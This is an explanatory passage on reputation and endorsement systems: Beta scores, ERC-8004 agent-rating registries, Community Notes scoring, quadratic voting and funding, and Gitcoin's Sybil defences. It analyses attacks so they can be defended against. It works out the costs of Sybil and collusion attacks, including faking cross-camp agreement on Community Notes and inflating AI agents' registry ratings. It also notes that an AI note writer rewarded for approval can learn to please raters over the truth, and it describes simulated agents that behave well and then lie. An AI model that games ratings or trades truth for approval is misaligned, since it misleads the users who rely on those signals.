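The formula assumes that before any reports arrive, an account's true rate of good behaviour is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The score is the expected value of that rate given the reports. This is the same as starting every account with one imaginary good report and one bad one, so a new account scores 0.5. Three good reports and no bad ones give 4/5, or 0.80, while 95 good and 5 bad give 96/102, or 0.94. A plain average would rank the account with three reports higher, at 100% against 95%.

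If the reports show whether an account's past votes proved right, the score can also set the weight of its next vote. In the jury model, a vote from someone who is right with probability $p$ changes the odds by a factor of $p/(1-p)$, and the best weight is the logarithm of that factor. A voter with a score of 0.75 gets a weight of 1.10, as much as five or six voters with a score of 0.55, who get 0.20 each. A score of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, so even a thousand new accounts that start at that score have no effect on the result.

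These weights still assume that voters decide independently, so a thousand Sybil accounts with good records would each get full weight. Setting the weights also requires someone to find out which voters were right.

### Why newcomers have to be trusted less

An account with two good reports and five bad ones scores 0.33. If its owner can open a new account for free, they can start again at 0.5. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, where people deal with one another repeatedly and can change names for free, members have to treat newcomers worse than established members, because otherwise anyone could cheat, take a new name and start again. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage too, but Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement does substantially better while names stay free.

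Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, list this practice, known as whitewashing, and the Sybil attack as classic threats that are provably hard to eliminate in open systems.

The newcomer's score is effectively a floor, because anyone whose name scores less can switch to a new one. A platform can lower the floor by starting everyone with nine imaginary bad reports instead of one, which makes the score $(r+1)/(r+s+10)$. A new account then scores 0.1, and only accounts that score less gain by dropping their names. But an honest newcomer needs eight good reports in a row to reach 0.5.

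Friedman and Resnick suggested two solutions. A platform could charge for names, or a trusted body could give each person a single name for life without revealing who holds it, much like a personhood credential.

### Reviews from proven buyers

Shops can make a record harder to fake by accepting reviews only from buyers, or by labelling buyers' reviews. Expedia took hotel reviews only from customers who had booked through it, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared the same hotels on both sites in *Promotional Reviews* (2014). Independent hotels, which have more to gain from faking than chains do, had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor. Hotels whose neighbours had a strong reason to fake had relatively more one- and two-star reviews there. Requiring a booking therefore seems to have kept out many fake reviews.

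A seller can still pay for the purchase. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The recruits bought the product, posted a five-star review and got their money back. Suppose a gadget sells for $20, costs $5 to make and deliver, and the marketplace keeps 15% of the price. Each refunded purchase costs the seller $8, plus whatever the reviewer charges. That is many times the price of a fake like, but a seller who expects hundreds of extra sales can afford it.

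Real buyers also tend to give high ratings. In 2015 Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers found that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars, compared with an average of 3.8 for hotels on TripAdvisor. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that eBay sellers had 99.3% positive feedback on average, with a median of 100%. Some of these high ratings reflect quality, because bad sellers lose customers and leave. But disappointed buyers often write nothing, and buyers may also hesitate to harm someone they have dealt with. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden blame this reluctance for the steady rise of ratings on an online labour market, which they call reputation inflation.

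When nearly everyone scores near the top, each review carries less information. Suppose 99% of a good seller's reviews are positive, compared with 97% of a poor seller's. After 100 reviews, a good seller typically has one bad review, and a poor seller has at most one about 19% of the time. If the rates were 90% and 70%, a poor seller would almost never match the good seller's record.

### AI agents that rate one another

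ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which software agents have identities and rate one another. It is meant to let an agent look up what earlier customers thought of a stranger before paying. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base within days. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating on the three chains up to 13 May, about 155,000, for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

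| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry has an optional field for proof of payment but doesn't check the proof. Reviewers might have paid without submitting any, so the researchers checked payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the kind of dollar payment that agents on Base normally use.

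The registry's own summary is a plain average. To raise an average of $m$ over $n$ ratings to a threshold $\tau$ on a 100-point scale, an attacker needs

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau} \right\rceil$$

ratings of 100, where the brackets mean rounding up. An agent with two ratings that average 86 needs one more to pass 90. One was also enough for the median agent on each chain, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

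The registry does not enforce a 100-point scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Honest users also distort the averages, because some rate out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybil accounts when the same account had supplied their first funds, directly or through a chain of others. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, since an exchange or a company that sets up accounts for its customers could fund many separate people. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged accounts were probably rating lists of agents automatically rather than promoting anyone.

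The researchers propose six repairs:

- Separate working agents from reserved names. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the chain, had a valid file listing a service.
- Give each type of rating a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the average with a median or trimmed mean, and cap each reviewer's influence. One reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require evidence of a payment or completed task.
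- Make a rating cost more as its influence grows.
- Group reviewers who share a source of funds, and limit the influence of each group.

The median would help least where ratings are scarce. Agents on Base had 4.3 ratings on average, so five fake ratings would usually control the median too. Proof of payment is more promising, but it needs a defence like Anduin's against attackers who pay their own agents. The repairs therefore depend on one another. Grouping reviewers is probably the hardest to keep working, because attackers can learn to fund their accounts from different places.

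### Records that attackers build, borrow or buy

An attacker can build a good record and then exploit it. With the Beta formula, the score of an account that makes 200 honest small sales and then cheats five buyers falls only from 0.995 to 0.971. The usual advice, as the former Amazon engineer glinden (2023) puts it in *Book excerpt*, is that trust should be "hard to gain and easy to lose". Weighting each report by the value of the sale would also help, since the small sales would then count for little.

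Another remedy is to give old reports less weight. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a service where AI agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. It uses the Beta formula but halves each report's weight every three days. After a month without new reports, 200 good ones count for about a fifth of one report, and five new bad ones would then bring the score down to 0.17. But bad reports lose weight just as quickly. A cheat with five bad reports and no good ones scores 0.14 at first and 0.46 after two weeks, nearly the same as a new name.

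In simulations, Cairn caught 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then gave only wrong answers. Their scores recovered as the evidence faded, and other agents used them again until the system flagged them again, harming the agents that relied on them each time. On a detection measure where 1 is perfect, Cairn scored 0.94 when low-scoring agents still got some of the work, but 0.07 when agents refused to deal with any low-scoring peer, because nobody then collected new evidence about liars. Cairn also withstood accounts that slandered honest agents while those accounts were a minority, but as they approached half of all raters, it began to flag nearly all the honest agents.

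An attacker can also carry trust from one activity to another. Platforms often have little evidence of an agent's skill at a particular task, so they borrow from its record on related tasks. Suppose an agent has one perfect result on an easy task and no results on a harder one. If the easy task counts with weight $\beta$, the agent's estimated score on the hard task is $\beta \cdot 1/\beta$, which equals 1 however small $\beta$ is. Xia and Wang showed that an attacker could use this to control which agent is chosen with a single fabricated result. In their test, the shortfall in competence rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1.

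They found that refusing to borrow for agents with no direct evidence limits the damage, although an attacker can get around the rule by paying for some direct evidence. The Beta formula's imaginary reports would also help, since the same agent would score only 0.52 with a $\beta$ of 0.1, but a thousand easy successes would raise its score to 0.99.

Buying a record takes even less time. ERC-8004 makes the sale easy because each agent's identity is a transferable token that keeps its ratings when sold. A registry could reset the record at each transfer, but the owner could instead sell the private key that controls the account, and no transfer would appear. A reader can then only watch for a sudden change in the account's behavior.

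### How Community Notes scores a note

An account's record shows how it has behaved, but people with good records can still vote for their own side. Community Notes, which X began as a pilot in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, is designed to correct for this. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same basic algorithm.

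The system predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity, and $i_n$ is the note term. The viewpoint scores $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale, and their product is large when both are on the same side. The system estimates all these values together from the ratings alone, choosing those that fit best, with a penalty for large values. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice the scale mostly follows political opinion.

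Only the note term determines whether a note has enough support, because the other terms capture influences on ratings that are unrelated to the note's quality. The term $i_u$ captures a rater's general generosity, and $f_u f_n$ captures support from raters who share the note's viewpoint. The penalty on the note term is 0.15, five times the 0.03 penalty on the viewpoint scores (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). The fit therefore favors attributing support to shared viewpoint whenever that could explain it.

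The note term must be at least 0.40, and the note's viewpoint must be between −0.5 and 0.5. These were still the main conditions in November 2026, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*. He also shows how the penalty works. If $k$ ratings exceed what the other terms predict by $\bar r$ on average, then

$$i_n = \bar r\cdot\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

which is as if every note started with about nine ratings that pull it towards zero.

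Suppose the average and the rater's generosity together predict 0.2 for every rater, and raters are at either −0.5 or 0.5 on the viewpoint scale. A "helpful" rating then exceeds the prediction by 0.8. If ten people on each side rate a note helpful, viewpoint explains none of this excess, and the note term is 0.8 × 20/28.97, or 0.55, which is high enough for X to show the note. The table gives results for other sets of ratings, calculated with the same penalties and with the raters' own scores held fixed.

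| Ratings | "Helpful" ratings | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful from each side | 20 | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 helpful from each side | 10 | 0.42 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 helpful from each side | 8 | 0.38 | 0 | No |
| 10 helpful from one side, 10 not helpful from the other | 10 | 0.21 | 0.74 | No |
| 60 helpful from one side only | 60 | 0.33 | 0.83 | No |

An approval count would rank the last note first. Under this model, even a million more ratings from the same side would raise its note term to only 0.36.

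The penalty can also cause a helpful rating to lower a note's score. Nine ratings that each exceed the prediction by 0.8 give a note term of 0.401, just enough to qualify. If a generous rater whose predicted rating is 0.7 then also marks the note helpful, that rating exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, and the note term drops to 0.395. Laprevotte points out that any supporting rating that exceeds the prediction by less than 0.40 counts against a note.

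### How many notes people see, and when

Most notes never appear. Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed 10.0% of 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024. Laprevotte counted 91,670 displayed notes out of 857,256 written between November 2025 and August 2026 (10.7%). *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, and by then most people who will see the post have usually seen it.

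Low quality explains only part of this. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 notes that met the main conditions except for the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Among the notes in that third that were at least six months old, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

Ratings keep coming in after a note is displayed, and Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Once a note appeared, people who usually agreed with its author rated it up more, and people who usually disagreed rated it down more. The researchers conclude that these negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. Some of those notes may have deserved to go, since a wider audience can spot mistakes that the first raters missed.

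The notes that do appear seem mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That study covered only one topic and only notes written by people.

### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, while human contributors still rate them. Late that year, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator put the AI share of helpful notes at 11% in December and about 18% in early January. By June 2026, one AI writer run by X's Community Notes team produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, report that X displayed 86% more notes a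 day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

The AI writer uses ratings sparingly. It deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, and its notes received only 22% of all ratings in June. Even so, ratings per note fell by 35% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of notes submitted grew 1.59 times, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). Because of the penalty described above, fewer ratings per note means that more good notes stay hidden.

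X's team also trained the AI writer on what raters had found helpful. That should produce notes people like, and people more readily like notes that cite good sources and stick to the facts. But the training rewards approval rather than truth, so the writer can learn to please both sides on subjects where both are wrong. Raters who check the sources are the main protection against this, and they now have less time for each note.

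### Raters who organise

The simplest attack on Community Notes is to vote a note down. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy's medical treatment and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost that status. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged its subscribers to rate notes. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although the note might have lost support anyway.

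Truong and colleagues used simulated raters to test the published algorithm, which already removes raters who keep disagreeing with the final result. This filter failed when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought helpful, because the hostile raters had begun to shift the result itself. The algorithm then suppressed every helpful note. Suppressing chosen targets took between 5% and 20% of raters. An organiser needs 12% only among the raters of a single note, which is far fewer people than 12% of everyone on X. Half of the notes X displays have 57 ratings or fewer, so a few dozen subscribers could outnumber the other raters.

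Making notes harder to suppress can also make them easier to promote. Laprevotte proposes that X also display a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight separate measures, as those of five notes already displayed. In a replay of past ratings, this rule added 35,945 notes. Raters whom X had sampled at random judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had chosen. With the added rule, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under the present system, but five such accounts could promote 17.7% of their targets, up from 4.0%.

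### Accounts that pose as both camps

A bridging system like this one gives the most influence to agreement between opposed groups, so an attacker has a reason to fake that agreement. An account's viewpoint score depends only on how it has rated notes, so one person can build accounts that appear to belong to opposite camps and then have them all support the same note.

Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X simulated this on X's past data. Among notes with at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% of those with below-median scores could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The share was 31.6% for all those below the threshold, because many were already close. The team estimated a cost of about $30 per note, almost all of it for keeping ten phone-verified accounts for a month.

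These figures apply to the scoring formula alone. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. As part of this research, it added a check that uses ratings it requests from contributors it selects. If a note scores much worse among them than among all raters, X does not display it.

To pass that check, an attacker needs enough accounts for X to select some of them by chance. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the attack would need a hundred times as many accounts and cost about $3,000 a note. A well-funded campaign could still pay that for one important note. Reusing the accounts for other notes would spread the cost but make the group easier to detect. Once a bad note is on display, it attracts more raters, who can vote it down.

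The method also protects only against one-sided voting along the division it measures. With one viewpoint scale, left and right have to agree, but people on both sides who own the same cryptocurrency could vote together for a misleading note about it and look like a genuine consensus. More scales might catch this, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the system might then treat differences in tone or humour as opposing camps. X has kept to one scale.

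## Endorsement that costs the endorser something

Someone who rates a bad Community Note as helpful loses at most some influence over later notes. A platform can require more of its endorsers, such as a fee, one of a limited number of votes, a deposit they may lose, or an hour's work. The endorsement can then be a *costly signal*, which is informative because sending it falsely would lose the sender more than they gained. But a cheat who expects to gain enough will meet almost any such requirement, so the requirement alone does not make an endorsement honest.

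### When a cost separates good from bad

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a cost does separate people, using the example of education. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see a degree. For any signal, write $G$ for what a sender gains if others believe it and $C$ for what it costs to send. The signal separates good senders from bad ones only if

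$$G_{\text{good}} > C_{\text{good}} \quad\text{and}\quad G_{\text{bad}} < C_{\text{bad}}$$

In Spence's numerical example, employers pay 2 to people they think are productive and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs a productive person 0.5 and an unproductive person 1, because productive people find studying easier. Suppose employers pay the higher wage to anyone with at least $y$ units. Reaching $y$ then raises anyone's wage by 1, which is worth the cost to unproductive people only if $y$ is below 1 and to productive people only if $y$ is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts them correctly, even though education doesn't raise productivity in this example.

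The sorting can also be wasteful. With a threshold of 1.9, productive people spend 0.95 on proving themselves, when a threshold of 1.1 would sort them just as well for 0.55. In the MIT lecture note *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, Autor (2016) concludes that a free market can produce too much information, because what people reveal may be worth less to society than what they spend on revealing it.

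Biologists arrived at a similar idea separately. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is convincing because it is a handicap that a weak bird could not bear. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen showed mathematically that such displays can stay honest if the same display harms a weak animal more than a strong one.

Most fees are the same for everyone. Such a fee $P$ separates good participants from bad ones only if the good ones gain more from the signal, so that $G_{\text{good}} > P > G_{\text{bad}}$. Suppose a promoted listing brings a seller of phone chargers 100 new buyers, and each sale earns €2. Buyers of a good charger come back for two more, so its seller gains €600, while the seller of a bad charger gains €200. Any fee between those amounts keeps out only the bad seller. The economist Phillip Nelson used this reasoning in 1974 to explain how expensive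 advertising can inform buyers even when it contains no facts. But if the bad seller saves €5 on each charger by using dangerous parts, the 100 buyers are worth €700 to that seller, and any fee that keeps out the bad seller also keeps out the good one.

### Paid badges on X

For years, a blue tick on Twitter meant the company had confirmed that an account belonged to a particular public figure, such as a journalist or politician. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the tick for $8 a month. Within days, somebody bought one for an account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. According to Android Central's *The EU just slapped X with a €120 million fine*, anyone who pays for a subscription and has a display name, a profile picture and a phone number can now get the tick.

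An $8 fee separates people by how much they want the badge. A scammer posing as a bank's help desk may earn thousands from a single victim, while an ordinary member gains only a little visibility, so the fee is more likely to deter the honest member. The old tick was free and meant that someone at the company had checked a fact about the account.

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, two years after opening its investigation. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists X's misleading badge as the first of three grounds for the fine. The Commission found that the badge exposes users to scams, including impersonation (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The other grounds concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data.

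A monthly fee is more useful against large numbers of accounts. Phone codes for 1,000 X accounts cost about $100 in total at the average price, but 1,000 badges cost $8,000 every month. At two cents a like, a supplier would have to sell 400 likes a month from each account to cover the fee. X could count only the likes of paying members, but that would also exclude most of its honest users.

### A limited number of endorsements

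A platform can make endorsements scarce without charging money. If members can give only two a month, each endorsement uses up a chance to endorse something else, whether the member is rich or poor. Members therefore have a reason to save their endorsements for what they value most.

Economists use this method in their own hiring. Since 2006 the American Economic Association has let each new PhD on the job market signal special interest to just two employers. Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tested a similar rule on a Korean dating site, where most participants received two free virtual roses to attach to invitations. An invitation with a rose was about 20% more likely to be accepted. The roses were informative only because each sender had so few.

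The limit fails if people can pay to exceed it. On Freelancer.com, where people compete for small online jobs, members can apply for six jobs a month for free. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, report that paying $4.99 a month raises this to 50 applications, and paying $8.95 raises it to 100. That works out to under ten cents per application, which is cheap for anyone who expects to win even one job. In their data, the average job attracted about 51 applicants.

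A budget can also let people show how strongly they feel. In *quadratic voting*, casting $n$ votes on one question takes $n^2$ credits. A member with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five votes on each of four. The first vote on a question takes 1 credit and the tenth takes 19, so members cast many votes only where they care a great deal. If members pay in money, the rule also limits the influence of the rich, because a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes.

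The same square root gives more votes to anyone who can split a budget across accounts. With 100 credits, one account gets 10 votes, but 25 accounts with 4 credits each get 50. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) measures this effect in five organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. It takes 50 proposals and calculates how much money an attacker would need to match the voting power of everyone who took part. Under quadratic voting with free splitting, the average ranges from $6,400 at Compound to $74,900 at Uniswap. The attacker would need between 1,172 and 4,039 times as much if each token carried one vote. A visible attack might bring out more honest voters and raise the cost, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

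Charging for each account gives quadratic voting only limited protection. If an account costs $c$ dollars to open, an attacker gets the most votes by putting another $c$ dollars of tokens in each, which yields $1/(2\sqrt{c})$ votes per dollar. An honest holder with $10,000 in a single account has 100 votes. An attacker with the same money gets about 15,800 votes if accounts cost ten cents, 5,000 if they cost a dollar and 500 if they cost $100. Quadratic voting therefore needs something like a personhood credential, which stops people from opening a second account at any price.

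Even verified people can cooperate to get around the rule. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) gives the simplest case, where two voters each care about a different project. If each spends 100 credits on their own project, each project gets 10 votes. If both voters instead spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets $2\sqrt{50}$, or about 14 votes. The rule treats agreement between two people as stronger evidence than one person's enthusiasm, but here the agreement comes only from trading votes.

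### Stakes, and who decides that an endorsement was false

A *stake* is money or standing that an endorser loses if the endorsement turns out to be false. Unlike a fee, a stake goes back to an honest endorser, so the cost can be high for cheats and low for everyone else, as Spence's condition requires.

Suppose a false endorsement earns €50 and the platform catches one in ten. A cheat who forfeits a stake of $S$ when caught loses $0.1 \times S$ on average, so the stake must exceed €500 to make cheating unprofitable. (If cheats also have to hand back the €50, anything over €450 is enough.) In general, the stake must exceed $g/p$, where $g$ is the gain and $p$ is the chance of being caught. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) likewise argues that penalties for fraud must exceed the amount stolen to make up for undetected cases.

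Honest people also bear some of this cost. If the judges wrongly rule 1% of honest endorsements false, a €500 stake costs honest endorsers an average of €5 per endorsement. Few people would pay that to recommend a plumber. If the platform catches only one false endorsement in fifty, the stake has to rise to €2,500, which raises the average cost of mistakes to €25. Tying up the money also costs some people more than others. Locking away €500 for a month costs about €2 in lost interest for someone whose savings earn 5% a year, but €12.50 for someone who has to borrow the money at 30%.

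These sums assume that somebody can tell a false endorsement from a true one. Proof of Humanity, a public registry of people on the Ethereum blockchain, shows how difficult that can be. It relies on Kleros, an online court whose jurors vote on disputes. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ* sets out the procedure:

1. An applicant submits a name, a photo and a video, and pays a deposit.
2. An existing member vouches for the applicant. Members may vouch for any number of people, but each vouch supports only one application at a time.
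3. For three and a half days, anyone can challenge the application.
4. If nobody challenges it, or the challenge fails, the applicant joins the registry for a year and gets the deposit back.

Challengers must also put down a deposit. Proof of Humanity's *Proof Humanity Tutorial (Remove & Challenge)* explains that a successful challenger gets this deposit back along with the applicant's, minus court fees, and that someone who challenges a valid profile loses their deposit. People who vouch for an applicant risk no money, but they all lose their own places in the registry if the court rejects the applicant as a duplicate or an identity thief.

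The deposit therefore has to both deter cheats and pay the people who look for them. In *Deposit and Challenge Requests*, a discussion among members, a newcomer complained that applicants could lose 0.128 ether, then about $500, over a typing error in the account address they showed on video. Another member was sympathetic but explained that the deposit was just large enough to make challenging worth the effort. A smaller deposit would hurt honest people less, but fewer people would search for fakes, and each fake would be more likely to get through. The newcomer pointed out that many applicants lived in Latin America, where $500 is a lot of money.

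Challengers mostly caught mistakes. *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward*, by a critic who wanted to replace the court, says that about one applicant in twenty was challenged for an incorrect submission, such as a sheet of paper covering part of the chin, and that challenges on other grounds were rare. The critic estimates that challengers and the court took about 80 ether from honest applicants, equivalent to about 600 deposits of 0.128 ether each.

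Applications without a vouch could not be challenged, so some challengers looked for one with a mistake, vouched for it themselves, and then challenged it to win the deposit. The penalty for vouchers did not apply because it covered only duplication and identity theft, not typing errors. Requiring vouchers to deposit more money than the challenger's reward would make this trick unprofitable, but it would also make honest members slower to vouch.

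The jurors also have a financial interest, because they must buy and lock up Kleros's own token to serve. At the time of the critic's post, the minimum was worth about $260. The court is more likely to select jurors who lock up more, and it takes tokens from those who vote against the majority. Kleros hopes that honest jurors will converge on the truth because it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. The critic replies that jurors will instead try to guess how the largest token holders will vote. This matters most in unclear cases. A typing error is easy to verify, but jurors have little evidence when someone may have paid a real person to register and hand over the account.

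That kind of fraud is also hard to deter with a deposit. Someone who pays 1,000 real people to register gets every deposit back if nobody objects, and can use the same money for the next 1,000. Members who spot a fake after the three and a half days can ask for its removal, but the critic says they earn nothing for doing so before the profile comes up for renewal. Kleros accepts that if deepfakes become undetectable, the registry will need other kinds of evidence.

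### Quadratic funding

Gifts of money are costly endorsements too, and some funders use them to decide where to spend much larger sums. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, and his co-authors designed *quadratic funding* for projects that benefit many people, such as free software. Such projects usually receive too little, because each donor considers only their own benefit. In quadratic funding, a project that receives gifts $c_1, c_2, \dots$ gets

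$$F = \left(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2}+\dots\right)^2$$

and a sponsor pays the difference between $F$ and the gifts. A single gift of €100 yields €100, with nothing from the sponsor. If 25 people give €4 each, the project receives $(25 \times 2)^2$, or €2,500, because 25 separate people have shown that they value it.

The square root also makes up for donors considering only their own benefit. Let $s$ be the sum of the square roots of the donations. One more euro from donor $i$ raises the project's funding by $s/\sqrt{c_i}$ euros. If the last euro of funding is worth $v_i$ to that donor, they keep giving until $v_i \cdot s/\sqrt{c_i} = 1$, which means $v_i = \sqrt{c_i}/s$. These values add up to 1 over all donors, so giving stops at the best level of funding, where the last euro is worth one euro to all donors together. Buterin and colleagues prove this for selfish donors, assuming that the sponsor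 can tell people apart.

Without that assumption, one person can split €100 over 25 fake accounts and turn it into €2,500. If that person owns the project, they get the gifts back, so the fake endorsement costs them only the price of the accounts. This reverses Spence's condition, because an honest donor gives up the money.

Real people can also exploit the formula. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes project owners who back each other. If two owners each give €100 to their own project, each project receives €100. If they each give €50 to both projects, each project receives €200. This gain, like the gain from fake accounts, shrinks when the sponsor's money is limited. Suppose a sponsor has €10,000 but the formula awards honest projects €50,000 in total, so all awards are reduced proportionally. The €2,400 that the fake accounts would have added becomes about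 €460, and the honest projects lose that amount.

### How Gitcoin responded

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, adopted quadratic funding soon after it was proposed. Each round distributed a fixed pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000. In the fourteenth round, in 2022, Gitcoin's fraud team classed 16,073 of 44,886 contributors as Sybil accounts, according to the platform's *GR14 Governance Brief*. The team estimated that it had kept $879,000, or 25.4%, from going to fraud. Many of those accounts apparently belonged to people hoping that cryptocurrency projects would later give free tokens to active users. The team planned to check whether its detection method was overfitting, so some of the 16,073 may have been honest donors.

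Gitcoin first asked donors to collect proofs of identity from various services, which many found tiresome. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, by Joel_m and umarkhaneth, later explained why no formula could solve the problem using the donations alone. Suppose that splitting a gift across accounts never brings in more of the sponsor's money. Alice and Bob might be one person with two accounts, so the formula cannot give them more than it would give a single donor of the same total. The same argument then combines that donor with the next, until only one remains, and a single donor attracts no money from the sponsor. A formula that is completely safe from Sybil accounts is therefore the same as ordinary donation. Any rule that lets many small donors outweigh one large donor with the same money also rewards the large donor for posing as many, unless the platform has other evidence about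 who is who.

The platform responded by weakening the reward for similar-looking donors. In the original formula, each pair of donors to a project adds $2\sqrt{c_i c_j}$ to the sponsor's contribution. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a replacement that compares pairs of groups, where each group is everyone who gave to a particular project in the round. Two groups add money to a project only if some of its donors belong only to the first group and others only to the second. Each gift counts in a group in proportion to the share of the donor's money that went to that group's project.

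The table applies both formulas to a project that receives €4 from each of 25 accounts, before any scaling to fit the pool.

| What the 25 accounts also give | Total spent | Sponsor adds, original formula | Sponsor adds, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €100 | €2,400 | €0 |
| €4 each to the same second project | €200 | €2,400 | €0 |
| €4 each to 25 different projects | €200 | €2,400 | €1,200 |
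| €1 each to 25 different projects | €125 | €2,400 | €480 |

The simplest attack now earns nothing, but an attacker who makes the accounts look different still gains. Joel_m and umarkhaneth simulated attacks on a past round with about 4,000 donors by having new Sybil accounts divide up existing gifts in various ways. Even 1,000 of these accounts raised a project's share of the funding by at most 0.2 percentage points, though the two acknowledged that other attacks might work better.

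Gitcoin also began scoring each donor's account from 0 to 100 by comparing its transaction history with those of known people and known Sybil accounts. This saved donors from having to prove who they were, but one member replied that the community he was bringing in had hardly used Ethereum and would probably not qualify. The team had no list of confirmed fakes to test the scores against, so it relied on a staff member's rough judgement of how legitimate each project seemed. It found that the new methods moved money towards those that seemed more legitimate.

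By 2025, 32 of the 38 rounds since late 2023 had used the new formula or a blend of the old and new ones, distributing about $4 million. Miller and colleagues, who designed the new formula, interviewed eight volunteers who ran rounds. Six said the old formula favoured the most popular projects, which several called a "popularity contest", and all eight thought the new one distributed money better. The interviews cannot show whether better projects won. Half the volunteers worried that the new formula gave people less reason to take part, since under the old one a donor could feel that one dollar might bring in a hundred. One volunteer noted that the new formula penalises people who independently reach the same good judgement.

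In an October 2025 round, the rules could not distinguish an honest project's loyal supporters from a cluster of fake ones. Recon, which makes a software extension, ranked fifth of 48 projects by money raised but 28th by money from the sponsor. According to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), only nine of the donations it received, worth about $150, qualified for matching, and four of those came from people who had given to no other project. Recon's co-founder had spent considerable time promoting the fundraiser.

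That round also offered other methods, and a partner organisation, Giveth, ran the quadratic funding. In 2025 Gitcoin closed the unit that had been its main business, saying it now wanted to find promising projects to invest in (Gitcoin, 2025).

### Effort, before and after language models

Writing a personal letter used to take effort, so the reader could treat the letter as a sign of interest. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured what happened to this signal when software began writing the letters. An application is an endorsement of oneself, but detailed reviews and letters of recommendation once required the same kind of effort.

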